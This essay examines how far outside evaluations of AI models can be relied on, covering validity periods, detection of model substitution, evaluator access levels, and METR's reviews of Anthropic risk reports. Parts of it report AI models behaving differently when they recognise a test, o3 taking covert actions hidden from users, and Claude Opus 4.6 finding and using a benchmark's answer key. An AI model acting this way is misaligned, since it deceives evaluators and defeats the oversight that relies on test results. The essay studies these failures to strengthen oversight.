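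The inspectors need to know only how quickly a country could finish if it cheated, because the interval is meant to leave other governments time to respond. They don't have to estimate how likely the country is to cheat.

For an AI model, the equivalent of conversion time can be close to zero. A developer can put a new checkpoint behind an interface in an afternoon, and a user could misuse it that evening. No practical interval between inspections would be short enough. The reasoning behind the nuclear method therefore supports assessing a change before release, as the EU's Code of Practice requires for deliberate changes.

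### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing has moved between visits, which keeps an earlier measurement valid for much longer than it would be otherwise. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge", which it has lost in Iran.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began. The agency's statements have become steadily more serious since then:

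- In November 2025, it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of declared material at the affected sites. It wanted a special report from Iran on the location and state of the material, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.
- In a letter of 29 January 2026, it warned that without information and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted material. The letter appears in a Persian text of a later agency report, Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).
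- By June 2026, after nearly a year without access, it described verification as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice", a phrase quoted in Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*.
- On 13 November 2026, it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports.

The missing stock includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency estimates that turning compounds of such uranium into bomb parts would take three weeks at most. By 13 November, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 74 weeks, roughly 25 times as long.

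This does not show that Iran has made a bomb, or even moved the uranium. In an accountant's terms, the agency has disclaimed an opinion, and Tabnak also points out that the report is not proof of diversion. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, offered weaker evidence than a seal would provide when he said in June that the widespread impression was that the stock was still where it had been before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

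Both the war and Iran's refusal to allow inspections have kept the inspectors out. Iran argues that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. The agency has acknowledged that the attacks already carried out created an unprecedented situation.

New cameras would not restore the old finding, because they would show only what happens after they are installed. The inspectors would first have to find the uranium and measure it again. They have no old finding to restore for one enrichment plant near Isfahan, because they had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

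### The chance that somebody has changed the model

An outsider who relies on a report about an AI model is in a similar position if the developer can change the model without telling anyone. He can at least calculate how quickly his confidence should fall. The following figures are only an illustration.

Suppose material changes to the model arrive at random, every 60 days on average. The chance that none has happened after t days is e^(−t/60). If he wants to be 90% sure that the conclusion still holds, he sets this equal to 0.9 and solves for t:

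t = −ln(0.9) × 60 ≈ 6.3 days

The report is good for about six days. This is much shorter than the average gap of 60 days between changes because random changes often come soon after one another. The chance that nothing has changed is only 37% after 60 days and 22% after 90 days, the period many Australian valuers use.

| Required chance that nothing has changed | Validity period |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3 days |
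| 90% | 6 days |
| 80% | 13 days |
| 50% | 42 days |

Other parts of the system can change too. If the developer also changes the filters around the model every 30 days on average, some change occurs every 20 days on average, and the 90% period drops to two days. If instead the filters stay the same and only one model change in five would affect the conclusion, such a change occurs every 300 days on average, and the period is about a month.

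The result fits the warning of "days or weeks" from Brundage and colleagues but does not confirm it, because the 60-day figure is invented. The assumption of randomness is also doubtful. Developers plan their releases, and a customer who knows the date of the next one should not use an average.

The formula would be largely unnecessary if the developer announced every material change, because the report could then remain in force until the next announcement. Brundage and colleagues propose a system close to that of nuclear inspectors, who combine visits with cameras. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of the interface.

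A customer could detect some changes on their own by sending the model the same hundred requests every morning. If it refused 97 of them yesterday and 80 today, somebody has probably changed something. But a new checkpoint might refuse the same 97 and still behave differently on other requests.

### The time until a successor is dangerous

Even a developer that announces every change will eventually replace its model with a more capable one. To estimate when a successor might become dangerous, an evaluator needs a measure of capability and a growth rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplies both. Its measure, the "time horizon", is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

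If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

time left = doubling time × log₂(danger threshold ÷ upper bound on the measured horizon)

Suppose the evaluator's best estimate of a model's time horizon is 2 hours, the upper bound is 5 hours, and experts have set the danger threshold at 40 hours. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, which is 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 267 days if it doubles every 89 days. Starting from the best estimate would give 17 months at the slower rate, so uncertainty about the measurement shortens the period, as it does with the tablets.

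Both doubling times come from real data. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a figure of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that counts the tasks a model completes 80% of the time.

The calculated validity period depends heavily on the year the trend starts. METR's January figures also include a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Three doublings would then take 393 or about 588 days instead of 267. An evaluator could more than double a report's validity period by including older models in the trend.

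METR's later measurements show how this can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, or about 3.6 hours. Over 2019–2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and that trend fitted the data well. An evaluator worried about a threshold of 14 hours would have expected models to reach it after two doublings, or about 14 months. Seven months later, in March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, so the threshold was reached in at most half the forecast time. This is only one comparison, between models from two companies.

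A more basic problem is that the Mythos result, "at least 16 hours", is a lower bound, and the formula needs an upper one. METR cautioned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true horizon were exactly 16 hours, 1.3 doublings would remain before it reached 40 hours, which is about five months at the four-month rate and 118 days at the faster one. If it were already 40 hours, no time would remain. METR's result is consistent with both cases. METR also called its June figures for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol not robust.

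Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they are slow to produce. At least one skilled person, and preferably several, must spend a working week on a task to establish that it takes 40 hours.

### Getting more out of the same model

The doubling formula applies to successors of the tested checkpoint. It does not mean that the checkpoint itself will become dangerous in 267 days, because its weights are fixed, although people can find better ways to use it.

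Evaluators call this elicitation. They might write clearer instructions, give the model a program to run its code in, allow it several attempts, let it use more computing power for each answer, or train it briefly on examples of the task. None of these requires building a new model from scratch, and only the last changes the model's weights.

Checkpoint 14 solved 58 of 100 hacking tasks, when the developer's threshold for extra safeguards was 60. It may have failed five of the others only because it lost track of what it had already tried. With a notebook to write in, it may solve those five as well and score 63. The evaluator's 58 was correct for the tools he used, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the most the checkpoint could ever do.

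An evaluator can allow for this with a margin. If he thinks better elicitation could make the 5-hour bound four times as long, he should start the calculation from 20 hours. That leaves one doubling before 40 hours, which takes four months or 89 days. The factor of four is a guess, but he could improve it by comparing the model's results with poor tools and good ones. He might also count some gains twice, since part of the trend between models may come from better tools.

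The margin matters most when outsiders have a copy of the weights, because a developer who learns of a dangerous new technique cannot withdraw that copy or block the technique from being used on it. If outsiders can use the model only through an interface, the developer can try to do either.

A report that looks ahead should therefore keep the tested checkpoint separate from its successors. For an evaluator with a 5-hour bound and no margin, it might read:

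> On 1 March, the evaluator estimated that checkpoint 14 had a time horizon of at most 5 hours with the tools listed in the annex. This finding lapses if the developer changes the checkpoint or anyone demonstrates a substantially better way of using it. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, a successor could reach the 40-hour threshold around 23 November. The evaluator should test the developer's newest model by 1 September.

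The 12 weeks between the September test and the November date give the developer time to add safeguards. If a new model proves to be ahead of the trend before then, the November date is no longer valid and the evaluator has to calculate a new one.

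## What can an outside evaluator of an AI model not see?

The evaluator who reported on checkpoint 14 had only the developer's word that this was the model he was testing. He had access only to the interface, so he couldn't see the model's internals, training history or other checkpoints, or the safeguards around it. He also couldn't easily confirm that customers were getting the version he tested.

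### Behind the interface

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Customers usually see only the chosen token, which makes testing slower. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70% of the time, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can get this figure from a single reply, while one who sees only text has to ask about 2,000 times to estimate it within two percentage points.

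Sending more requests can't replace access to the rest of the model's internals. The model computes its probabilities from activations, the intermediate numbers it produces on the way to an answer, and these can contain information that never appears in the text.

The training history matters because a model may have memorised what it seems to work out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. This is less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings, and people have posted TikZ animals online. Without access to the training data, an outside evaluator can't tell how much of the drawing was new.

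Developers also have checkpoints that they don't sell, including "helpful-only" versions that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. When the customer version refuses a question about weapons, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to answer. Asking the helpful-only version would help the evaluator find out.

Safeguards outside the model cause a similar confusion. Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests and counts 990 refusals. If a filter stopped 950 of them and the model refused 40 of the remaining 50, the product refused 99% of the requests, but the model refused only 80% of those it received. If the developer loosened the filter next month, the product's refusal rate could drop sharply even if the model's weights stayed the same.

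### The version tested and the version sold

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may want to give evaluators one version of a model and customers another, because the most cautious model is not always the most useful one. The versions can also differ for innocent reasons, since developers often keep changing a model in the weeks before release. Many companies also sell access to models that someone else developed and published, and they can save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

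Providers may not notice a change themselves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's replies worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model.

The obvious ways to check whether a provider has substituted a different model work badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several. When asked what they were, models could often name their family or developer, but rarely their size. The researchers also trained software to distinguish the text of original models from that of "quantized" copies, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. It was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Another test, which compared the overall pattern of replies, became useless when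 only a fifth of the replies came from the substitute. Comparing token probabilities worked much better, but the auditor needs a separate copy of the genuine model, and a provider can simply stop returning the probabilities.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, improves on this using only text. The auditor runs each reply through their own copy of the advertised model to measure how improbable the reply is. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift these measurements for all the replies together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still very improbable and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

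The company tested this by mixing replies from a substitute model into those of the advertised one. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

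The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. If five of every 100 providers cheat and the method catches all five, it would also flag six or seven honest ones at a 6.9% rate. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a provider but not enough to accuse it.

None of this works for a model whose weights are secret, because the auditor has no copy to compare with. The auditor can still look for changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the answer. On its least random setting, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token, but for these few prompts the first token varies from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

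If a prompt returns each of two tokens half the time, three requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time by chance. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about once in a thousand times. So if all five suddenly stop varying, something has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

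Eight changes in 1,219 days of monitoring (53 × 23) is one every 152 days per service. Replacing the invented 60 days with 152 in the earlier formula for how quickly confidence should fall lengthens the 90% validity period from six days to 16. This estimate is still rough because the services were inexpensive, the method doesn't show whether a change matters, and the researchers counted only changes with at least four steady days on each side.

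*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tracks token probabilities instead. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities. The researchers also warn that providers may change the model, software or hardware behind an interface even when they promise a fixed version.

These methods detect changes since the first measurement, so they can't show that the evaluator measured the right model to begin with. Trusted hardware could show this, but the developer has to agree to set it up. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program and weights they are running, and in a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by only about 3%. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing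 about its design. If the evaluator printed the identifier in the report and the chip confirmed it to customers, customers would know they had the tested version.

### Access, data and computing power

A developer that won't show an evaluator a model's internals might offer more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when extra queries can make up for missing access. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of answers it received and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times.

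The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Each classifier gives yes-or-no answers, and the probe received between 4 and 100 answers at a time.

In the second task, the probe had to detect manipulated answers. A dishonest developer might receive one question and report the model's answer to another. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and swapped half the answers, choosing each swap so that the answer flipped but the model's apparent confidence stayed about the same.

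The third task used four real language models, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The goal was to use the probe to pick out the lies in 100 to 3,000 transcripts. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

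| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (fall in error) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, except with the smallest probes | 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated answers (rise in score) | About 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little |
| Lies (rise in score) | 0.13 from the first hidden layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 |

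The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers. An auditor with enough answers can calculate it, and looking inside the model adds little.

For manipulated answers, a probe given only the model's yes or no stayed at 0.50 regardless of its size or how much data it had, because a plausible false answer looks just like a true one. Access to every layer raised the average to about 0.69, so even an auditor with full access would often be wrong.

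With lies, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. The benefit of full access varied a lot between models, from 0.21 on Mistral's model to only 0.08 on Google's, where the text alone was already enough to detect most of the lies.

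The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies where a model chose a wrong answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers made the results slightly worse. The detectors may have learned to recognise an instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

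The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The small classifiers took only five inputs, and the fairness figures come from the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance. The researchers also had the right answers and complete access to the models they trained on, and an auditor of a secret model would have neither. The contrast between the tasks is more useful. More queries are probably a reasonable substitute for access to internals in a fairness audit, but they would be nearly useless for checking whether a developer reports its model's answers honestly.

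### Three access levels

Evaluators need a way to describe what they received. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each including everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, the model's written reasoning, other checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | Outline of the training data and internal tests, details of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
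| AL2 | Token probabilities, filter responses, further training on the evaluator's own examples | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | All activations, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | Cases where the release depends on the result |

An evaluator with only a customer account falls below AL1. Charnock and colleagues classify this as no access before release, because the evaluator can't find a danger until the public also has the model.

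Each access level also covers how much time the evaluator gets. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and AL3 would need more. Two outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they thought developers could already provide AL2.

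Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can replace another, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. The two groups disagree mostly because they have different problems in mind. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with dangerous capabilities and hidden flaws. Unlike a fairness gap, which shows up in every batch of answers, a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up in any practical number of queries.

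### No failures in 1,000 tests

Even a perfect set of queries supports only a limited conclusion. Say the evaluator sends 1,000 requests for malicious software, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with his result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

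p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails no more than about 0.3% of the time. The true rate may be zero, but a 0.3% rate would produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses. For larger samples, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses, at most |
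|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure. That may be affordable for short requests that software can grade, but not if an expert has to read every reply.

The tests must also be independent. If he wrote 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, he has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

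The bound holds only if real use resembles the test. All 1,000 test requests might be in English, while 5% of real requests are in Korean and the model fails on a fifth of those. The Korean requests alone would then cause 10,000 failures in a million uses, more than three times the supposed maximum. Skilled attackers also won't send requests like the evaluator's.

### Models that recognise a test

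An evaluator could add Korean requests to his test, but it is much harder to correct for evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such remarks 0.8% of the time in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but found signs of the same recognition in the model's activations 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, wrote the article with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing.

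A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so the more important evidence is about behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding what it was doing from its users. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

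This is worse for the calculation above than a small sample. If a model fails 2% of the time in ordinary use but never when a request looks like a test, a million test-like requests would produce no failures and an upper bound of 0.0003%, which is thousands of times too low. Each additional request would make the evaluator more confident, but the bound would still be wrong.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable than it is. BrowseComp is a benchmark of difficult questions that a model has to research online. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

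### Restricting the claim

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a procedure called TRACE for deciding which conclusions survive this problem. They don't claim that models are aware in any philosophical sense. They want to know only whether behaviour differs between settings that look like a test and settings that look like ordinary use, and they call the difference the evaluation differential:

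differential = rate in test-like settings − rate in ordinary settings

An evaluator can't tell from an average across tests and ordinary use whether a model behaves differently in the two. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use averages 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both.

The auditor goes through five steps:

1. She writes down the exact claim, the behaviour it concerns, the model version and the intended use.
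2. She prepares test-like and ordinary-looking settings for the same tasks, and checks whether independent raters can tell them apart.
3. She collects whatever evidence of recognition her access allows, from behaviour and written reasoning to activations.
4. She runs the tasks again in the ordinary-looking settings and removes possible clues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. She keeps, weakens or withdraws the claim.

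The last step depends on what kind of claim it is:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | It did so in a test | The claim stands for the tested conditions |
| "The model does this 5% of the time" | Behaviour differs between settings | The auditor weakens the claim, perhaps to a range |
| "The model does this less than 10% of the time" | Tests suppress the behaviour enough to hide a breach | The auditor withdraws the claim for ordinary use |
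| Any of these | Nobody can estimate the difference | The auditor treats the claim as weakened and lists the evidence she needs |

In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. Other evidence suggests that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use. The rate in use is then 25%, and the auditor has to withdraw a claim that the test seemed to confirm.

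The −20 is an assumption, and the real figure is hard to estimate. The o3 experiment comes close to measuring it. The rate differed by 11 points when the researchers removed the reasoning about tests. If a developer had promised a rate below 20%, o3 would have passed the normal test and failed the edited one. However, a test with some of the reasoning removed is still not ordinary use.

The second step is probably the weakest. A model may detect clues that human raters miss, and some tasks, such as an elaborate scenario designed to elicit deception, have no ordinary version. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and would leave such claims undetermined. They have applied TRACE only to published accounts of earlier evaluations, so nobody yet knows how often it would uphold a useful claim.

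Much of TRACE needs no special access, though. The evaluator who counted refusals could use it with a customer account, and might write:

The original claim, that the model refuses at least 99.7% of requests for malicious software, was narrowed to the claim that checkpoint 14 refused all 1,000 test requests. The evaluator did not repeat those requests as part of ordinary programming work, so he gives no refusal rate for customers.

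### The dispute over white-box access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It wants them to have at least the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train the model further. If a developer can suppress a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic has done with some of its models, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it says they should get the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show they don't need it.

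The best argument for this is that outsiders cannot run some of the crucial experiments. Nobody with a customer account could have edited o3's reasoning. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only the interface did not.

Their own results are a reason for caution about what access can achieve. A probe that reads activations can score 0.98 on familiar lies and fail on unfamiliar ones, and an evaluator can't know in advance which kind a model will tell. Apollo says that activations are harder to disguise through training than text is, which is plausible, but that doesn't make them easy to interpret. Apollo also tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

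Developers have several reasons to refuse access. Bucknall and colleagues note that the weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. Activations and token probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design. Training data may contain personal information or trade secrets, or, less sympathetically, a developer may want to hide it because of possible copyright claims. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising visitors takes up staff time.

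Most of these objections concern how evaluators get access. They can study activations through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room with a temporary account that records what they do. Other industries already handle confidential inspections this way, and Charnock and colleagues think the same measures would probably be enough here. Evaluators could also be placed inside the company.

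Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers. If an evaluator runs private test questions on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them, and a later model could learn the answers in training. The more closely an evaluator works with the model, the harder it is to keep future tests secret. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect developers much better than evaluators.

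## How do AI evaluators state the limits of their reports?

Outsiders see only what an evaluator publishes, however much access he gets. To judge how far to rely on his report, they need to know which version of the model he assessed, the date his findings apply to, what he did not see, what the developer redacted, and what would change his conclusion.

METR did its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It could not train GPT-4 further, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which OpenAI acknowledged had improvements relevant to METR's tests. METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model.

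METR now labels its reports by company involvement. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a list on METR's website, labels the reports on GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 "Partnership" and those on the Chinese DeepSeek models "No company involvement". METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Readers can't tell from these labels what the evaluator might have missed, just as they can't from "distant assessment" on a medicine factory's certificate.

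### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews arguments that developers make about their own models. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and gives METR private material to check them against. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk for a newer model. The *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research.

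| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Text reviewed | Draft of 26 October | Versions of 11 February and 3 March | February report and its expected update |
| Is the risk very low? | METR agrees | METR agrees | METR agrees |
| Is the evidence good enough? | Mostly | Several supporting claims are weak | No |

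METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August 2025, and Anthropic fixed many of the faults METR found before sending the final version on 26 October. METR grades faults as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one is likely to affect a report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor faults and 6 significant ones, while the published review lists 9 and 3. Because METR gave both sets of figures, readers can tell that Anthropic's argument was weaker before METR reviewed it.

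In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and recommended that readers use the first. This seems the right choice, because the first shows how well Anthropic originally argued its case.

Anthropic had not yet updated its public report to match the text of 3 March, so METR was partly reviewing a document that outsiders could not read. METR expected the public version to have the same content, though not necessarily the same wording, and promised an updated review if any change materially affected its opinions. It made the same promise in May. The promise resembles the surveyors' rule that a material change ends reliance on an old inspection, but it covers only changes to Anthropic's text, so it would not oblige METR to look again if Anthropic gave the model new tools and left the text alone.

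Unlike a calibration laboratory, METR extended its 2025 conclusion beyond what it had examined. It agreed that sabotage risk would also be low for other models within a scope that Anthropic had defined, and that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope. Its view of Opus 4.1 rests partly on details that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't fully check it.

### What METR had to take on trust

For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to roughly match the best performance Anthropic had seen.

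METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know that Anthropic responded but not whether it confirmed each assumption. METR tried to check the answers, as an accountant would check a company's written assurances. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system. By publication, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

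One interview is weak evidence. If one in ten relevant employees knew of a mistake in the answers, a single random interview would miss it 90% of the time, and ten would miss it about 35% of the time.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave things out. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could well have been an honest mistake, so it is worth checking assurances even from a trusted developer.

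METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic explained its method, but METR said it could not directly verify the figures.

### Redactions that readers can see

Suppose a risk report contains the sentence "The model solved 58 of 100 tasks." If the developer blacks out the 58, readers can see that a number is missing, but if it deletes the whole sentence, they won't know that there was a test.

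In its 2025 report, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could confirm this. METR also considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were good, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any missing information was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

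The redactions covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. Anthropic withheld these details on the grounds that they could help people misuse AI or help its competitors. METR found the redactions justified on balance and identified only two that were material to its assessment: the estimates of training computation and some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report still describes what kind of information Anthropic had shared on these two points.

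Anthropic also checked METR's own review before publication, as their non-disclosure agreement required, and changed nothing. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information and would not try to approve the conclusions. This is probably enough when the review is favourable, but it offers less protection when the developer dislikes the result.

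### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

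The size of the sample matters more than the miscount. If 15 employees answer a question and all say no, up to 18% of all employees might still say yes, even if the 15 were a random sample. This is the same calculation as for a model with no failures in 1,000 tests.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. An accountant who found good evidence elsewhere could simply give a clean opinion. METR's two-part answer is more informative, but Anthropic could truthfully quote only the agreement.

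METR's March review also depended on what had happened since release. It would have been less confident, it wrote, if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to reveal itself. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 40% chance of causing a visible incident in its first month. After a quiet month, the suspicion falls to:

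(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3%

If a dangerous model would usually wait before doing harm, so that the chance of a visible incident was only 5%, seeing no incident would lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only from 5% to 4.8%.

In its explanation, METR names one thing that could change its conclusion, a serious incident. In 2025, it had similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

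### When the evaluator has no firm answer

In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said none of them was robust. Publishing all three is more honest than picking one, but it leaves readers to choose. If, hypothetically, the values were 10, 20 and 80 hours and the danger threshold were 40 hours, a developer could quote the 10 and a critic the 80. Readers who cannot tell which value is best should at least not treat the lowest as a finding that the model is safe.

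Apollo Research reportedly decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Such a decision is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, so a developer would mislead its customers by saying only that an outside evaluator had tested the model.

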